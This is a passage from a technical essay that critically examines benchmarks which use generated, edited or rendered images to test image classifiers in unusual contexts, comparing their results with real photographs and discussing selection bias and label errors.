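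The surrogate models used to select ImageNet-D's images should score exactly zero on it, but they don't always when they are rerun. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured 17.6% for CLIP ViT-L/14 on the background images in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, and a ResNet50 baseline in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training methods scores 10.22% on the full set. Presumably a different checkpoint, prompt or label list is enough to change the closest predictions. The three CLIP models that took no part in the selection score 18.7% to 21.5% on the same background images, hardly better than the rerun CLIP ViT-L/14.

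Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of mining from that of generation. They selected ImageNet photographs in the same way, keeping those that the surrogates misclassified, and compared them with ImageNet-D.

| Model | ImageNet | Mined ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
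| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

ImageNet-D presents this as a test of transfer, meaning that new models also misclassify the images that known models misclassify, and concludes that failures transfer about as well for generated images as for photographs. That seems right. But the photographs are ordinary ImageNet pictures, not chosen for unusual contexts, and selecting the ones that known models misclassify was enough to lower CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, compared with 46 points on ImageNet-D. Some of the 57-point drop may come from wrong labels, which ImageNet contains and which this selection would also concentrate. Even so, a drop of this size can occur without unusual contexts or synthetic images. The experiment also does not test the transfer that matters most for prediction, from generated images of a context to photographs of the same context.

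### Does ImageNet-D put models in the right order?

A mined set might still rank models usefully. Zhang and colleagues list scores on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-D for 25 models, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.90. ObjectNet covers the same 113 classes in real and often awkward settings, but it is not a matched set, because its photographs vary in several ways at once and do not vary texture or material.

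Most of the agreement comes from differences between families of models. All three CLIP models beat all 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy would not have predicted this, since it puts CLIP ahead in only 24 of those 51 pairings. The result is more convincing because three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should have made ImageNet-D harder for other CLIP models. The vision-language models score highest in both columns, but their lead on ImageNet-D is weak evidence because they had only two answers to choose from.

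Within the 17 classifiers, the rank correlation falls to 0.70, and ImageNet-D reverses the ObjectNet order of 30 of the 136 pairs. Plain ImageNet accuracy reverses only four, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Someone choosing among these networks for ObjectNet-like photographs would therefore have done better to use ImageNet accuracy alone. Wide ResNet50 is the worst case. It beats VGG16 by nearly seven points on ObjectNet but loses to it by more than one on ImageNet-D. ResNet101 and ResNet152 take the top two places on ImageNet-D even though they are also close relatives of the ResNet50 used to select its images, so that selection probably doesn't explain Wide ResNet50's result.

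Among the CLIP models, ViT-B/16 leads ViT-B/32 by 11 points on ObjectNet but by only 0.3 on ImageNet-D. Between the vision-language models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the gap instead widens from less than two points on ObjectNet to 22 on ImageNet-D.

Scores for later models raise the same difficulty as model B in the worked example. In Sahota's test, AIMv2, a large image encoder trained differently from CLIP, classified 41.92% of ImageNet-D correctly, against 25.07% for CLIP ViT-B/32. AIMv2 may be more robust in unusual contexts, and it is the larger network. But it may also just fail on images that the surrogates classified correctly, which ImageNet-D no longer contains.

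### How much of the difficulty is specific to generated images

Zhang and colleagues collected easy generated images, meaning those the surrogates had classified correctly, for training. They took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for ten more epochs, either on ImageNet alone or on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra images. The extra images were either easy generated images or ImageNet photographs, with the same number per class. Accuracies are in per cent.

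| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.4 |
| Easy generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

The third row should be compared with the second, because extra examples of the tested classes help whatever their source. Extra generated images improve the score by 17.5 points more than extra photographs do on ImageNet-D, and by 1.3 points more on ObjectNet. They also close about two fifths of the network's gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-D, although none of them are hard images.

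If the network had learned to ignore backgrounds in general, we would expect more of the gain to carry over to the ObjectNet photographs. It may instead have learned what a ladle looks like in Stable Diffusion's images, or in these particular 547 contexts, which presumably occur in both the training and test images. Knowledge of those contexts would be little help in recognizing a ladle lying upside down on a bed. Zhang and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by training on generated images of objects in ordinary settings, but they did not.

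Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds instead. A segmentation model split each image into separate objects, and CLIP ViT-L/14 classified one of them, cropped and set on plain grey. Accuracy on the ImageNet-D background images rose from 17.6% to 60.4% when they chose the object that a group of CLIP models classified with the highest confidence. It reached 68.0% when they used the true label to choose the object, but that label isn't available in real use. With objects chosen by true label, the newer model SigLIP apparently reached 78.5%.

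So CLIP can recognise most of these objects as drawn, which suggests that the drawing style is not the main obstacle. Some of the improvement probably arises because the images were selected partly for CLIP ViT-L/14's own failures, so almost any change to them would correct some errors. Cropping also makes the object larger. AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives both the object's outline and the background, improved less, from 23.5% to 44.7% with the same way of picking.

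The two experiments tested different networks, so their results need not conflict. A ResNet18 trained only on ImageNet photographs may well have trouble with the look of generated images, while CLIP, which was trained on far more images and did well on the unmined pool, fails mainly because of the surroundings. The generator-specific part of the deficit could therefore be large for one model and small for another, which would also help explain why ImageNet-D is poor at ranking ordinary classifiers.

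### Background effects in real photographs

Barbu and colleagues reported that models performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' table, ImageNet-trained classifiers are 34 to 37 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the four CLIP models are 8 to 20 points less accurate. These drops come from unusual angles as well as unusual rooms. They have since shrunk, and the documentation for InternVL, a large image-text model, lists 83.2% on ImageNet and 80.6% on ObjectNet.

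CounterAnimal comes closer to isolating the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal photographs from the nature-sharing site iNaturalist, removed poor ones by hand and labelled the background of each. They then compared one CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds within each class and kept the classes where it varied by more than five percentage points. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the class's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.62% on snow and 70.91% on grass. The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

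Wang and colleagues also used a model to select images, but they selected whole groups. They kept every usable photograph of a polar bear on grass, for example, including those that CLIP got right, so the group's error rate is a real error rate for that context. Choosing the most extreme groups still exaggerates the drop for the model used to choose them. That model, a ViT-B/32, loses 30.2 points, while three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data lose 22 to 24. This inflation of six to eight points is modest compared with ImageNet-D, where the surrogates were meant to score zero.

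Other CLIP models lose 9 to 24 points on CounterAnimal, and ImageNet-trained classifiers lose 8 to 20. When the architecture is the same, the ImageNet-trained networks lose less: a ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points after ImageNet training and 16.5 in OpenAI's CLIP. But CLIP does better on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. CounterAnimal and ObjectNet, both sets of real photographs, therefore give opposite rankings of the two families on unusual settings, and a synthetic benchmark can't match both. Wang and colleagues chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds to expose CLIP, so their ranking is hardly neutral.

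The next table compares the same two models on the different kinds of test. One generated set was made without any mining. For *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to give 1,650 ImageNet photographs 20 new backgrounds each. Drops are in percentage points and are measured from ImageNet to the test set, except for CounterAnimal, where they are measured from the easy group to the hard one.

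| Test set | Image source | Role of models in the selection | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Photographs | None | 13.1 | 35.3 |
| CounterAnimal | Photographs | Chose backgrounds | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| Edited backgrounds | Edited photographs | None | 23.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet-D | Generated | Chose single images | 46.1 | 55.0 |
| Mined ImageNet | Photographs | Chose single images | 56.9 | not tested |

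CLIP's two largest drops are on the two sets whose images were selected individually using models, and one of those sets consists of photographs. Its drop on the edited backgrounds is 7 to 11 points larger than its drops on the two sets of photographs that were not selected this way. Damage from the editing may explain part of that difference, since the baseline is the unedited originals.

Even on CounterAnimal, the background may not explain most of the drop. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from both groups, the gap for CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank only from 15.0 points to 8.5, so the animals in the hard group seem harder to identify for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues attributed even less of the gap to the background. They masked regions of each image to see which ones CLIP ViT-B/16 relied on, and attributed about 6% of its errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard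 group to the background. The overall error rates were 32.1% and 46.6%, so errors due to the background rose from about 2.0% of photographs to 3.4%, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most of the errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

That estimate is probably too low, because the background can change the model's choice between two cats when the choice is close, even if the model relies mostly on the animal. Rubinstein and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points may be too high, since their cropping also makes the animals more similar in size. Both estimates are far below the 46 points that CLIP ViT-B/16 loses on ImageNet-D.

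## Controlled comparisons that change one thing at a time

Neither ImageNet-D nor CounterAnimal isolates the effect of the background. Other image sets change only the context, as far as possible. Some researchers generate the ordinary and the unusual images by the same procedure, and others edit one part of a real photograph. A few have rebuilt computer-drawn scenes with real objects and photographed them.

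### Teaching the generator what a class looks like

If a prompt contains the word "plate", the generator draws the sort of plate that was common in its own training data, which may not be the sort found in ImageNet. Vendrow and colleagues found such mismatches in several classes, including the wrong subspecies of wolf and arch bridges with the wrong columns. To address this, they propose a "dataset interface", which takes a dataset and a requested change and returns new images that would fit into the dataset except for that change. ImageNet*, their interface for ImageNet, uses Textual Inversion, which adds new words to a text-to-image model's vocabulary.

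Before drawing anything, a text-to-image model converts each word of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Textual Inversion keeps the whole network fixed and searches for one new vector v that helps it predict the noise in photographs of the class:

v = the vector that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a [v]")‖²

Here x_t is a training photograph of the class with noise ε mixed in, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. Vendrow and colleagues ran this search for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 3,000 steps per class. The vector for plates then works like an invented word, so a tester can ask for "a photo of a [v] in the grass".

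The vector captures whatever the photographs of a class have in common, which for plates includes the food. This helps match the baseline, but it may also bring in the usual surroundings, so a vector learned from ships at sea could make it harder to generate a ship without water.

Two CLIP filters then remove images that don't fit their prompts. The first checks the object by requiring a minimum similarity between the image and the caption "a photo of a plate". The second checks the context in the same way, with a caption such as "a photo in the grass". Vendrow and colleagues set the context threshold by inspecting a few images at several levels of similarity and taking the lowest level at which every inspected image showed the context. They set the object threshold at the 20th percentile of the similarity scores of real ImageNet validation photographs of the same class.

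They used these tools to build a benchmark of 23 contexts. The table shows the percentage of generated images that passed the filters. It was 92.6% for images with no particular context, which only had to pass the object filter.

| Kind of change | Images that passed, by context (%) |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | grass 80.3, rocks 76.6, forest 67.3, road 64.5, beach 62.9, water 60.1 |
| Weather | snow 73.2, fog 59.3, rain 48.3 |
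| Lighting | bright sunlight 89.9, studio lighting 66.6, dusk 61.9, night 61.1 |
| Colour of the object | red 59.6, blue 59.1, green 51.3, yellow 43.3, orange 41.0 |
| Second object | flower 61.9, person 29.9 |
| Art style | oil painting 67.2, pencil sketch 61.8, embroidery 33.0 |

Vendrow and colleagues also had online workers check the images. Five workers judged each grid of 48 images, each marking all the images that showed a named class or a named context. The grids mixed generated images with Bing search results, results from a CLIP-based search of the web collection LAION, and ordinary ImageNet photographs as a control. The check covered five contexts (night, blue, beach, snow and sketch) and images with no particular context.

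Workers recognised both the object and the context more often in the generated images than in those from Bing. The LAION images showed the context about as often as the generated ones but were more likely to lack the object. Filtering the generated images raised their scores for both. This is good evidence that the interface produces images that match the prompt, at least in those five contexts. The workers did not judge whether an object was as hard to recognise as it would be in a photograph, and an image that is easy for workers to mark may also be easy for a classifier.

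### Does the filter remove hard images?

The object filter is designed so that it would also reject a fifth of the real validation photographs. Some of those are probably mislabelled, but many must be ordinary photographs that are hard because the object is small, half hidden or seen from an odd angle. Only 7.4% of the images generated with no particular context failed the same filter. So even before filtering, the generated images are more typical of their class than real photographs are, as measured by CLIP. Guidance, which pushes each picture towards its prompt, probably contributes to this.

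An invented example shows how filtering could go too far. Suppose a tester generates 100 images of plates in fog, but 20 of them contain no plate. Of the 80 valid images, 20 are hard, with a 60% error rate, and 60 are easy, with a 10% error rate. The true error rate on valid images is 22.5%. Without a filter, the tester would also count the 20 images with no plate as errors and report 38%. Suppose a filter then removes 18 of the images with no plate, 12 of the hard ones and three of the easy ones. The expected error rate on the remaining 67 images is 18.7%, so the filter has replaced a large overestimate with a smaller underestimate.

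The object filter removes 7% of the ordinary images but 70% of those with a person in them, so it probably removes different kinds of image from each set. If so, comparing drops would not cancel this bias. The context filter could bias the result in the opposite direction, because it keeps images in which CLIP clearly detects the fog, and thick fog hides plates better than thin fog does. Vendrow and colleagues do not report classifier accuracy on the rejected images, so the net direction of the bias is unknown. A simple test of the object filter would be to apply it to ImageNet's validation photographs and measure how much accuracy rises among those that pass.

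CLIP is also a poor choice of model to test on these images, because only images that CLIP matched well to their class names were kept. This selection favours CLIP, unlike the selection in ImageNet-D.

Excluding classes with fewer than five usable images also creates a selection effect. Vendrow and colleagues seem to have generated 50 images per class in each context, so a class drops out of a context when more than 90% of its images are unusable. The excluded combinations of class and context are likely to be the rarest, where testers most need generated images.

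### Plates, grass and food

Vendrow and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on images of plates in grass. With images from the interface, accuracy fell 15 points, from 90% on plates with no particular context to 75% on plates in grass. When they instead gave Stable Diffusion the plain prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", accuracy on the resulting images was 2%, which would suggest a much greater weakness to grass.

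Plates from the interface usually hold food, as ImageNet's do, but plain Stable Diffusion generates almost only empty plates, even when the prompt doesn't mention grass. When the researchers prompted the interface for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%.

| Plates | No particular setting | In grass |
|---|---|---|
| As in ImageNet, usually with food | 90% | 75% |
| Empty | 6% | 2% (plain Stable Diffusion) |

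Removing the food lowers accuracy by 84 points, more than five times the drop from adding grass. The bottom row does not show that grass lowers accuracy by only four points on empty plates, because the two figures come from different procedures and accuracy was already close to zero. A tester who compared the 2% with the 90% baseline would have attributed an 88-point drop to grass, but nearly all of that drop would have come from a confounding shift, the missing food.

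The plain prompt did reveal a large weakness, but it suggested the wrong cause. If the weakness to empty plates also exists on photographs, an engineer who responded by collecting more photographs of picnics would not have fixed it.

To check, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass. They present the classifier's answers as further confirmation that emptiness, not grass, causes the failure. The check is small but well designed. Taking the food off the plate changes little else in the photograph, so the results make a strong case that emptiness matters for that plate.

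A handful of photographs gives very little information about how often the failure happens. If a classifier misses two empty plates out of two, its true error rate could still be as low as about 22%, even if the photographs showed different plates. If it gets two out of two photographs of food on grass right, its error rate could be anything up to about 78%, so the result could not confirm the 25% measured on generated images. Testing a ranking of models also requires more than one classifier.

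The benchmark of 23 contexts had no check of this kind. Vendrow and colleagues ran many classifiers on it and computed, for each context, the average accuracy drop and the slope of the line relating each model's accuracy in that context to its accuracy on generated images with no particular context. Water and studio lighting caused similar drops, but water had the steeper slope, meaning that better classifiers gained more on images of objects in water than on images in studio lighting. Lighting changes in general had flatter slopes than background changes.

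These findings may well hold for photographs, but label errors could produce some of the same pattern. If all the models are marked wrong on the mislabeled images, their accuracies in that context fall by the same proportion, which flattens the slope. The workers' check makes large label errors unlikely in the contexts it covered. Most of the 23 contexts have neither a human check nor matched photographs, so the sizes of the drops and the order of the contexts remain predictions.

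### Editing a photograph instead

When a tester edits a real photograph, everything outside the edit closely matches the original. The original serves as the baseline, and the tester does not need to teach the generator what the object looks like.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, started from 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals in 373 classes, each with a mask, which is an outline marking which pixels belong to the animal. They made 11 edited versions of each, or 47,872 images in all. To change a background, they add noise to the photograph and let a diffusion model remove it again over 50 steps. After every step they put the animal back:

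x_{t−1} = M · x_animal + (1 − M) · x_background

M is one on the animal and zero elsewhere, and x_animal is the original photograph with the right amount of noise for that step. Because the animal goes back in while the image is still noisy, the network can blend it with the background, without the hard edge that cutting and pasting leaves. During the process, Li and colleagues' method can also push the background towards more or less visual detail, which they measure by the strength of the frequencies in the image.

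The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points for four models. The control column is for images that were noised and denoised in the same way but not pushed towards a different background.

| Edit | ResNet50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 4.88 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 5.32 | 3.75 | 11.56 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 8.43 | 4.86 | 15.28 |
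| Random background | 13.34 | 10.98 | 6.04 | 20.09 |
| Background chosen to mislead a classifier | 29.92 | 26.60 | 16.49 | 36.14 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.26 | 14.51 | 9.47 | 25.31 |

Li and colleagues report average drops of 9.23 points for complex backgrounds and 18.34 for small animals across the models they tested. They consider the damage from the editing process negligible by comparison. That is fair for most models, since the control lowers the ordinary classifiers' scores by between 0.7 and 2.1 points, but it accounts for almost a third of CLIP's drop on complex backgrounds. Before subtracting the control, CLIP appears more sensitive to complex backgrounds than ResNet50. Afterwards, ResNet50 has the larger drop, at 11.4 points compared with 10.4 for CLIP. Editing damage can therefore affect a ranking as well as the size of a drop, when it affects one model more than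 another.

For the images in the fifth row, a classifier's errors guided the generation, and the drops are 1.8 to 2.7 times as large as with random backgrounds. Like ImageNet-D, this set favors hard images, although here the generator was steered away from easy images rather than having them discarded afterward. The drops therefore do not estimate how often unusual backgrounds cause errors.

Even a controlled comparison can change two things at once. To test position, Li and colleagues first shrank the animals to 5% of the image, because a large animal leaves no room to move it. The shrinking accounts for 21.3 of the 26.5 points that ResNet50 loses on these images, which leaves about five for the change of position.

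Li and colleagues checked image quality automatically. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is lower when they are more alike. It was 15.57 for ImageNet-E with random backgrounds and 34.99 for the cut-and-paste images of ImageNet-9. They also ran two programs designed to detect images unlike a classifier's training data, and both scored the edited images close to ordinary ImageNet photographs. These checks describe the collection as a whole, so they would not reveal, say, that one animal in twenty had become hard to recognise. Li and colleagues also chose animals because animals usually appear without messy backgrounds, which keeps image quality high but leaves out household objects such as plates.

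ResNet50 had proved sensitive to backgrounds in edited images, so the team retrained it while randomly replacing the backgrounds of the 8,781 training images that had masks. Its accuracy on real photographs rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet, from 65.7% to 67.2% on ImageNet-v2, a newer collection, and from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs. This is some indirect evidence that the weakness also matters on real photographs, but varied training images often help for reasons unrelated to the weakness they were meant to fix, and none of these collections isolates the effect of the background.

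### What an unedited copy can rule out

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the choice of edits as well. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium, such as "photo" to "painting". A diffusion model redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping the layout, but no mask protects the object. The system then uses CLIP to check that the image changed in the same direction as the caption, and discards images that fail.

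The source photographs came from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on surroundings, with 50 photographs per class. As a control, Prabhu and colleagues ran every photograph through the diffusion model with its caption unchanged. Accuracies are in per cent and drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Unedited copy | Edited | Drop | Drop if 5% of edits lost the object |
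|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

All four models do almost as well on the unedited copies as on the originals, so passing a photograph through this diffusion model does little harm and does not explain the drops. The edit itself could still damage the image, because the copying procedure is designed to reproduce the photograph, whereas an edit requires the network to generate something new. The Fréchet inception distance from the originals was 13.6 for the copies and 55.4 for the edited images. Some of that increase comes from the intended change, but the distance does not show how much.

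The last column is calculated from the team's own human study. Fifteen people rated 50 edited images, giving them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the edit had worked, with background edits scoring lowest on the latter, at 3.3. They said the original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% no longer show the object and the classifier gets all of them wrong, its accuracy on the valid images is the measured accuracy divided by 0.95. This correction removes the whole accuracy drop for ConvNeXt and about two thirds of it for ResNet50.

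This calculation is pessimistic because a classifier may still give the original label by relying on the surroundings. The label error rate is also only a rough estimate, based on a sample of 50 images. Still, a seemingly low rate of label errors can explain most of a five-point drop. Prabhu and colleagues list such errors among their failure cases. In one, an edit to an image labeled "space bar" turns the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar.

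The two test sets also differ in composition. The original set has 50 photographs per class, but the 781 edited images are spread unevenly, with many more swimming caps than hockey pucks. If the classes with more edited images are harder to begin with, average accuracy will fall even if the edits have no effect. Comparing each edited image with its own original would avoid this problem. A failure on a photograph turned into a painting cannot be confirmed with real photographs, so edits of the medium should not count when the aim is to predict failures on photographs.

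### X-rays and the objects a generator removes by habit

Careless editing would hide one way that classifiers fail on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In many collections of X-rays, most patients with a drain also have a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Testing it on X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung would expose this, but such images are scarce. They make up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, one collection used for this work, and its test set has 16 of them.

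Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to remove signs of a collapsed lung while leaving the chest drain. Unless the drain is protected from the edit, the model tends to remove both, because they occur together in its training data. LANCE's method also removed both when the team tried it. With both gone, a classifier that uses the drain as a shortcut for detecting the disease would label the image correctly and appear robust.

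The team's solution uses two masks. The edit mask marks what must change, and the prompt has a strong influence only there. The keep mask marks what must stay, such as the drain, and the program restores that region after every denoising step. Everything outside both masks may change slightly so that the image stays coherent.

They made 628 X-rays this way that show a drain but no collapsed lung, and 2,774 with the signs of COVID-19 removed. The COVID-19 classifier's positive and negative training cases came from different sources, so it could use markings on the X-rays as a shortcut. For each disease, they also trained a second classifier on data that made the shortcut less useful.

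| Task | Classifier | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | With shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Less biased training | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | With shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Less biased training | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier is in some ways a better control than an unedited copy, because it is tested on the same images on which the first classifier fails. If the edits had left the disease in place or ruined the X-rays, the second classifier should have failed too. For COVID-19, it did no worse on the edited images than on real ones. For collapsed lungs, it did 12 points worse, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining reliance on the drain, though imperfect edits would have the same effect.

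The sizes of the drops are less certain. The edited sets contain only images without the disease, so accuracy on them reflects only false alarms, while the real test sets mix sick and healthy patients. The team does not report the classifier's accuracy on the 16 real X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung, which would be the obvious comparison. Sixteen images are too few to establish a rate of 17.9%, but enough to distinguish it easily from 93%. We can be fairly confident that the failure exists, because other researchers had already found on real X-rays that classifiers do significantly worse on this kind of patient. The edited images reproduced this known weakness and provided many more examples of it.

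Another of their experiments measures how much the editing method can affect the score. The task was to outline the lungs, and a score of 100 meant perfect overlap with a doctor's outline. A model trained on a large, varied collection scored 95.5 on the original X-rays. After the team edited the X-rays to show fluid in the lungs, the same model scored 93.9 with RadEdit's edits and 78.9 with LANCE's. The requested change was the same in both cases, so most of the 17-point loss with LANCE's method comes from the editing, which shifted the edges of the lungs so that the original outlines no longer fitted. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that a drop on edited images may not reflect real-world performance, because the edits may be poor.

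### Scenes rebuilt with real objects

Apart from the handful of plates, none of these studies photographed the scenes it had generated or edited. Two studies rebuilt synthetic scenes more systematically, but they rendered their images with the 3D program Blender, not a diffusion model. A rendered scene specifies the shape and position of every object, so label errors are rare and a person can copy the arrangement exactly. The results therefore show how well a carefully matched synthetic scene can predict results on a photograph, but they don't directly test diffusion models.

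For *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a digital copy of a real studio room, rendered digital copies of real objects in many positions, and ran the classifier ResNet-18 on the renderings. For each object, they picked five renderings that it classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated and photographed these ten scenes in the real room, using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera view. In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are harder to render.

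Most of the failures that the program found also occurred in the room, which is strong evidence that such failures exist in real photographs. The agreement rate does not give the failure rate on photographs, however, because the researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures. If the 85% agreement holds equally for both groups, and the classifier fails on 10% of all renderings, then on photographs it would fail in 85% of those cases and 15% of the rest. Its error rate on photographs would be 0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%, more than twice the rate on renderings. The study also tested only one classifier, so it gives no information about whether renderings rank models in the same order as photographs do.

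The baselines in *3DB* show a problem like the one with the plates. The classifier's accuracy on the team's bowl, rendered in an easy pose on a plain white background, was 17.5%, compared with 84% on ImageNet's photographs of bowls. For the baseball, it was 100% on the renders and 66% on the photographs. A single digital bowl does not represent bowls in general well, even if it is rendered faithfully. Leclerc and colleagues also found that an object's contents affected the classifier's answers, as with the empty plates. They filled a rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

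In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) tested vision-language models on rendered chess and poker scenes. They rebuilt 80 of the chess scenes with real pieces and photographed them, using ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight, and asked eight models to count the pieces. They averaged each model's answers at each number of pieces, then calculated two types of correlation between the averages for renderings and those for photographs. Both correlations were above 0.99 for six of the models. They were 0.93 and 0.91 for the small model Gemma3-4B, and only 0.64 and 0.75 for Gemma3-12B.

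High correlations like these are much easier to achieve than *3DB*'s 85%. Any model that gives larger answers when there are more pieces will have a high correlation, even if its answers are wrong. A model that counted every rendering correctly and gave one piece too many for every photograph would have a correlation of exactly 1, despite error rates of 0% on renderings and 100% on photographs. To test whether the errors carry over, Arnould and colleagues would have to compare error rates at each number of pieces, or check scene by scene whether a model gets both versions wrong.

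## Failure searches checked against real photographs

To rebuild a scene with real objects, the tester must already know which scene to build, but a failure search starts without that knowledge. A program generates images of a class in many contexts, runs the classifier on them, and looks for the contexts where the classifier fails most often. The tester then collects photographs that match the description of one of these contexts, usually from an image search engine or the web collection LAION, and runs the classifier on them.

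Such a search needs checking even if the generated images are perfect. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% in each of 1,230 contexts, and the program generates 16 images per context. By chance, about one context will show five or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 31%. Testing a second batch of generated images would reveal that this high rate was due to chance. If a failure persists in the second batch, only tests on real photographs can show whether it also occurs outside the generator.

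### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a search that needs no list of contexts. Google's text-to-image model Imagen draws images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies them. The search groups the misclassified images by wrong label and visual similarity. A captioning model then describes each group in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower". Imagen draws new images from the longer description, and the search measures whether the classifier fails on these more often than on images from the plain prompt. It then tries the sentences one at a time and drops adjectives to find a shorter description that still produces the failure.

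For each of three classes, the team chose one wrong label and generated images until the classifier had given that label 20 times. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, this took 9.1 million images.

| Generated images | All failures | Wrong label | Share given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard | 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.0032% |
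| Fly | 0.48% | bee | 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chain-link fence | 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chain-link fence | 1.73% |

The classifier mistakes flies for bees 497 times as often when they are on flowers, and crayfish for chain-link fences 3,721 times as often when they are in nets. The multiples are large mainly because these confusions almost never happen at baseline. Accuracy drops by only 3.6 percentage points with the flower and 5.4 with the net. Each rate is based on only 20 errors, so either multiple could be off by nearly a factor of two.

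Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with two other generators, using 30 images per prompt. With DALL·E 2, the classifier mistook nine flies on flowers for bees and four crayfish in nets for fences, but made neither mistake on the plain prompts. With Stable Diffusion, adding flowers raised the fly failures from one to two, and adding nets raised the crayfish failures from four to 16. Failures increased in all four comparisons, although one extra error on Stable Diffusion's flies is very weak evidence.

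The error rates differ widely between generators. The classifier labelled 30% of DALL·E 2's flies on flowers as bees, compared with 0.72% of Imagen's. It recognised only 18 of DALL·E 2's 30 plain flies. The scoring rules for the two generators may have differed slightly, but surely not enough to explain a fortyfold gap. At most one of the two rates can match the error rate on real photographs.

### Thirty photographs per query

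The team then searched Google for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and took 30 images for each. Misclassifications as "bee" rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and misclassifications as "chain-link fence" rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures "even extend to real photographs".

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the context made no difference. The two-sided probability is about 0.49 for the flies and 0.11 for the crayfish, so neither result is convincing alone. With 30 photographs on each side and no errors at baseline, the probability falls below 0.05 only with six or more errors in the context. The two results are more persuasive together, because all six errors occurred in the contexts that the search had predicted. A split that uneven,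 in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

The failures are probably more common on the photographs that Google returned than on Imagen's images. The classifier failed on 6.7% of the photographs of flies on flowers and 13.3% of those of crayfish in nets. On Imagen's images, the rates were 0.58% and 2.09% in a separate run that scored only the classifier's top answer. If photographs failed at those rates, the chance of two or more bee errors in 30 would be about 1%, and the chance of four or more fence errors would be about 0.3%. Taken at face value, the small counts imply that the failures are roughly eleven and six times as common on the photographs.

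### Are Imagen's ordinary images too easy?

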